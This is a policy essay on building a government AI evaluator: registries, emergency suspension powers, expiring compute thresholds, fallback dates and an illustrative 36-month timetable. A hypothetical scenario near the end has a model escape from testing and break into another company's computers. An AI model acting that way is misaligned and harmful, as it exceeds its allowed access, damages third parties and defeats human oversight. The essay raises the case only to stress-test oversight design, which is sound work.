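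The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 created a statutory authority, which began work in 1991. By then Britain had about six years' experience of licensing. But the Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In 1996 scientists cloned Dolly the sheep by cell nuclear replacement, which puts the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed and involves no fertilisation.

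On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the Act didn't cover embryos made this way, so the authority couldn't prevent reproductive cloning by refusing a licence. Parliament passed the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* 19 days later, making it a crime to place such an embryo in a woman. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Act's 1990 definition did cover cloned embryos. Emily Jackson, a member of the authority, explains in Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* that the judges read the words about fertilisation as specifying when the Act began to protect an embryo, rather than how it had to be created.

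The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* removed the assumption about fertilisation and let ministers expand the definition by regulation. That solved the problem of cloning, but scientists can now grow models of embryos from stem cells, and these fall outside the rules. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics considers the full embryo rules disproportionate for these models and wants the law to treat them as distinct from embryos, so a power to expand the definition of an embryo doesn't help. In 2024 two organisations published a voluntary code for this research, so Britain is again starting with a body of practice and no legal powers.

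The precedent offers some encouragement for building up experience before powers, but it gives no reason to expect experienced people to write definitions that last. The drafters in 1990 could consult specialists who had licensed embryo research for years, but those specialists couldn't have warned them about a technique that scientists thought impossible.

### Grant access to information first

A new evaluator should start with the right to know which advanced models exist, to read the developers' own test results and to test the models itself. Despite its expertise, Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't demand Anthropic's latest model. The EU's AI Office was small but could send formal questions almost as soon as it had the power to.

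In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a national registry of advanced models. Developers would confidentially tell the government how much computing power and data they had used, which tests they had run and what risks they knew about. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. The registry would initially cover models larger than any already in use, because governments know least about them. Hadfield expects the registry's staff to develop expertise by studying the disclosures, and later agencies could grow out of the registry.

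One serious objection is that a single collection of every developer's secrets would attract spies, and a new agency might guard it badly. Inspectors could reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive material only at the developer's offices. If disclosures arrive but staff rarely ask questions about them, the rule is failing, because the agency is collecting documents without learning from them.

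### Include a narrow emergency power

An agency also needs a way to stop an immediate danger before it finishes writing its rules. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) cites a government study of 16 rules, which took American agencies about four years on average to complete. Parliament banned reproductive cloning in less than three weeks, but a government can't count on acting that quickly against companies with many customers and lobbyists.

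The power could be limited to a 14-day suspension with written reasons, and only a judge could extend it. If a model is useful for 10 to 15 months, 14 days is about 3–5% of that time. Hadfield would require business customers to check that a model is registered, so suspending its registration would quickly cut off most sales.

The main risk of a power to suspend models is that an inexperienced agency will suspend a harmless one, or that a minister will use the power against a company he dislikes. A judge can limit the damage but can't undo it. Suspension also does little about a model that people have already downloaded. Officials privately threatening suspension to get concessions would be a sign of failure, since those cases would never reach a judge.

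### Make the first definitions expire

A reasonable lifetime for a first definition based on compute is about 15 months, because at the estimated rate of progress in algorithms, developers can by then match an old model with a tenth of the compute. A fixed expiry date also follows Bennear and Wiener's finding about set intervals.

But 15 months is far less than the four years an American rule usually takes, and the EPA has struggled to review its air standards every five years. The legislature would therefore have to let the agency replace the definition through a shorter procedure, perhaps with one round of public comments. Cohen and colleagues propose faster, repeated rulemaking of this kind for digital technology. A shorter procedure would give companies less time to object and less certainty about what they must do. McCray and colleagues suggest that some companies may prefer a bad but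 stable rule to a better one that disrupts their plans.

The default that applies after the expiry date matters as much as the date itself. If the rules lapse, companies that dislike them gain by delaying the replacement, and if the old definition continues, the expiry date has no effect. A better default is a threshold one-tenth as high, which gives companies a reason to help finish the replacement and the agency a reason to finish it before the extra work begins.

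The clearest sign of failure would be the legislature repeatedly extending the old definition, as Congress did with its deadline for food additives. An earlier sign would be many similar requests for exemptions. FAA staff told Bennear and Wiener that they treat such requests as evidence that a rule is out of date.

### Tie stricter powers to a test, with a fallback date

An evaluator should gain the power to block a model's release once it has shown that it can tell dangerous models from safe ones. An evaluator that can't do this will block some safe models and approve some dangerous ones, and companies will learn to treat its decisions as luck.

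A test without a deadline would let opponents block the power indefinitely by cutting the agency's budget until it failed the test. Whether technical work continues can easily depend on funding. Experts updated America's recommended daily allowances of nutrients about every five years while one agency provided core funding, but that funding ended in 1995, and sponsors then had to be found for each review. Without a deadline, the FDA took 43 years to settle all of its old device types.

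The law should therefore set a fallback date on which the power starts even if the agency hasn't passed. Critics could fairly object that this gives a dangerous power to a body that has just proved incompetent. Until the agency passes, another group of government-funded scientists could decide the technical questions if they pass the same test. If they fail too, the power should cover only obvious dangers, because nobody can yet judge the harder cases reliably.

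It would be a bad sign if the pass mark were lowered shortly before a test, or if ministers postponed the test while the agency had unfilled posts.

### Hire experts before delegating

An evaluator should have staff who can test models themselves before it lets outsiders make official findings. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's delegated engineers shows how hard it is to supervise technical work that an agency's own staff don't understand well.

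Governments pay less than AI companies, so an agency may be slow to hire a full team, and waiting for one would leave models untested that capable outside groups could test. Outsiders can start testing on the first day if the agency treats their results as advice. The agency should make their findings official only when its own staff can repeat a sample of the work.

Spending on outsiders can also help the agency. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a study of how American regulators deal with gene therapies and connected vehicles, found that these regulators use their resources to build expertise in other organisations as well as their own. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes, who both work for the AI company Norm Ai, suggest that AI systems could do a first review of applications. An agency would still need people who can recognise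 the AI's mistakes.

Planting errors in delegated reports, as suggested for the FAA, would show whether this rule is working. If the agency's staff catch fewer of them each year while the amount of delegated work grows, the rule is failing.

### Separate setting a threshold from applying it

In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but doesn't write the FAA's rules. Congress made it independent in 1975, after cargo doors on DC-10s failed in flight and critics alleged that the FAA, the manufacturer and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations. FAA staff can help with investigations but can't take part in deciding the probable cause.

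Transport authorities have adopted more than 80% of the board's recommendations. This suggests that an adviser can be influential without controlling the rules. However, the board could raise that percentage by recommending easy changes.

An AI evaluator also needs to separate setting a danger threshold from applying it. An official who does both, as the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) does, can hide a bad threshold by making exceptions.

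Separation is difficult when experts are scarce, because dividing 20 specialists into two teams may leave both too small. The EPA has found it useful to have the same staff follow the science continuously, whereas OSHA uses different people to review its old rules. A small evaluator could let the same scientists advise two senior officials, one responsible for the threshold and the other for individual decisions. The arrangement isn't working if many models score just below the threshold and the official responsible for it never hears about it.

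### Protect publication

Independent findings are of limited use if a minister or company can hide them or the evidence behind them, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. The National Academies, which set America's nutrition standards, have stronger protection because they don't let the government agencies that pay for a study choose its panel or approve the draft before publication.

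A law could require an AI evaluator to publish each result within 60 days. It could let companies and ministers see the result beforehand, but only to identify secrets. Details that could help attackers would still have to stay secret. An outside expert with a security clearance could confirm that the withheld evidence supported the published conclusion.

Researchers can test whether this works by comparing favourable and unfavourable reports. If the unfavourable ones take longer to appear or have more content missing, somebody is probably interfering.

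### Public, private and mixed evaluators

A government could follow these rules with its own evaluators, licensed private ones or a mixture.

| Type | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | Can handle secret material and needs no fees from clients | Salaries and political pressure |
| Licensed private evaluators | Can raise money and hire quickly | Depend on the companies they check |
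| Mixed | Each can check the other's work | Costs more, and responsibility can become unclear |

Hadfield makes the most detailed case for private evaluators. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not help a terrorist group build a biological weapon more than existing tools do. Several licensed companies would compete to develop tests for that outcome, and each AI developer would have to hire one of them. The government would check the licensed companies and could close down any that failed. Hadfield developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the developers choosing an evaluator.

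Developers may choose the most lenient evaluator. Hadfield replies that a lenient evaluator risks losing its licence and therefore its whole business. That deterrent is weaker when there are few developers. Suppose an evaluator has two equal clients, and a strict finding gives it a 50% chance of losing one. Its expected loss is 25% of its income, so the threat to its licence outweighs this only if the government catches more than 25% of lenient findings. With 20 equal clients, the expected loss is 2.5%, so the government needs to catch just over 2.5%. Advanced AI currently looks more like the two-client case. The government could assign evaluators instead of letting developers choose, but this would remove much of the competition that Hadfield wants.

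Hadfield also accepts that the system depends on the government's ability to supervise the evaluators, but thinks outcomes are easier to judge than methods. That is true of self-driving car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but much less true of biological weapons, because several years without an attack would be weak evidence that the tests are good.

The Federation of American Scientists wants to bring government-funded research centres into the American scheme, which would make it mixed. The centres don't need developers' money, but they already work for the agencies whose standards they would be checking, and many of their contracts are with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They may therefore be better at catching a developer's mistakes than at challenging the NSA's.

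A mixed system still seems best. The public body should carry out the most dangerous tests, with a research centre providing a second opinion. Licensed companies could check routine matters, such as whether a developer follows its own security procedures, once there is a standard to check against.

### A 36-month timetable

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a new public evaluator has to test 16 advanced models a year. A full evaluation takes 12 months of one person's work, and technical staff spend half their time on evaluations, so two people complete one evaluation a year. Each staff member costs $250,000 a year.

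| Month (illustrative) | Technical staff | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Registration, disclosure, access to models and the 14-day emergency power begin, using a first definition based on compute |
| 6 | 20 | Staff begin joint tests with outside evaluators |
| 12 | 28 | The agency proposes a new definition |
| 15 | 32 | The first definition expires |
| 18 | 34 | The agency takes the agreement test, and can refuse releases if it passes |
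| 24 | 36 | The agency retakes the test if it failed |
| 27 | 36 | Fallback date: the power to refuse releases starts anyway |
| 30 | 38 | The second definition expires |
| 36 | 40 | The agency starts licensing private evaluators for routine checks, if it has passed the test |

For the agreement test, an independent laboratory prepares 40 versions of a model and gives 20 of them a hidden dangerous ability. A team from the agency and an outside team separately decide which versions are dangerous. The agency passes if its team correctly identifies at least 17 of the 20 dangerous versions and at least 17 of the 20 harmless ones, and the two teams agree on at least 34 of the 40.

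Agreement alone would be a poor test, because two teams that called every version harmless would agree on all 40 and find none of the dangerous ones. The share of dangerous versions matters too. If only four were dangerous and each team picked four at random, the teams would still agree on about 33 of the 40 on average, compared with about 20 if 20 were dangerous and each team picked 20 at random. The test would still have a weakness, because planted abilities may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

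Now suppose the legislature cuts the budget in month eight and the agency stays at 20 people. It can complete ten evaluations a year instead of the 16 it needs, or only seven or eight if it moves five people to work on the new definition. But if it misses the deadline for the definition in month 15, the threshold falls tenfold. Suppose this raises the number of covered models to 30 a year. Even with all 20 people on their normal work, the agency could then evaluate only a third of them, so it would do better to finish the definition and accept the temporary loss of testing.

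The agency then fails the agreement test twice. The budget cut would have blocked the stricter power indefinitely, but because the law sets a fallback date, the power starts in month 27 and a research centre evaluates the models. At $800,000 each, 16 evaluations cost $12.8 million a year, while keeping the agency 16 people short saves $4 million, so the legislature has a financial reason to restore the agency's budget. The fallback works only if the law already provides the money for the centre, for instance through a compulsory fee on developers. The legislature could still repeal the arrangement, but would have to do so openly. The fallback also doesn't make up for the 19 months in which the agency was too small.

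In a separate scenario, the budget is safe but a serious incident occurs in month six. A model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers. The developer reports this within three days, as the law requires, and the agency suspends the model the next day. The agency can do this only if its emergency power covers models still in testing.

All 20 staff working for 14 days provide about nine person-months of work, which isn't enough for a full evaluation even if they could divide it perfectly. They can still gather enough evidence to ask a judge for another 28 days. The full six weeks provide about 28 person-months, enough for two evaluations, but the agency's other work stops during that time, including preparation for the new definition, which is still due in month 15.

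Legislators will probably want to immediately give the agency the power to refuse releases. Because the law already has a fallback arrangement, they can move its start from month 27 to month nine instead of designing a new system in a few weeks. The research centre would make the technical findings until the agency passed its test. Legislators might also rewrite the definition to cover only hacking, because that was the danger in the news, but the replacement due in month 15 would limit how long that mistake lasted.

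The research centre can do this only if it has contracts, secure computers and access to models by month nine. The evaluator should therefore arrange all three soon after the law takes effect, even though it wouldn't need the centre until month 27 under the original timetable.
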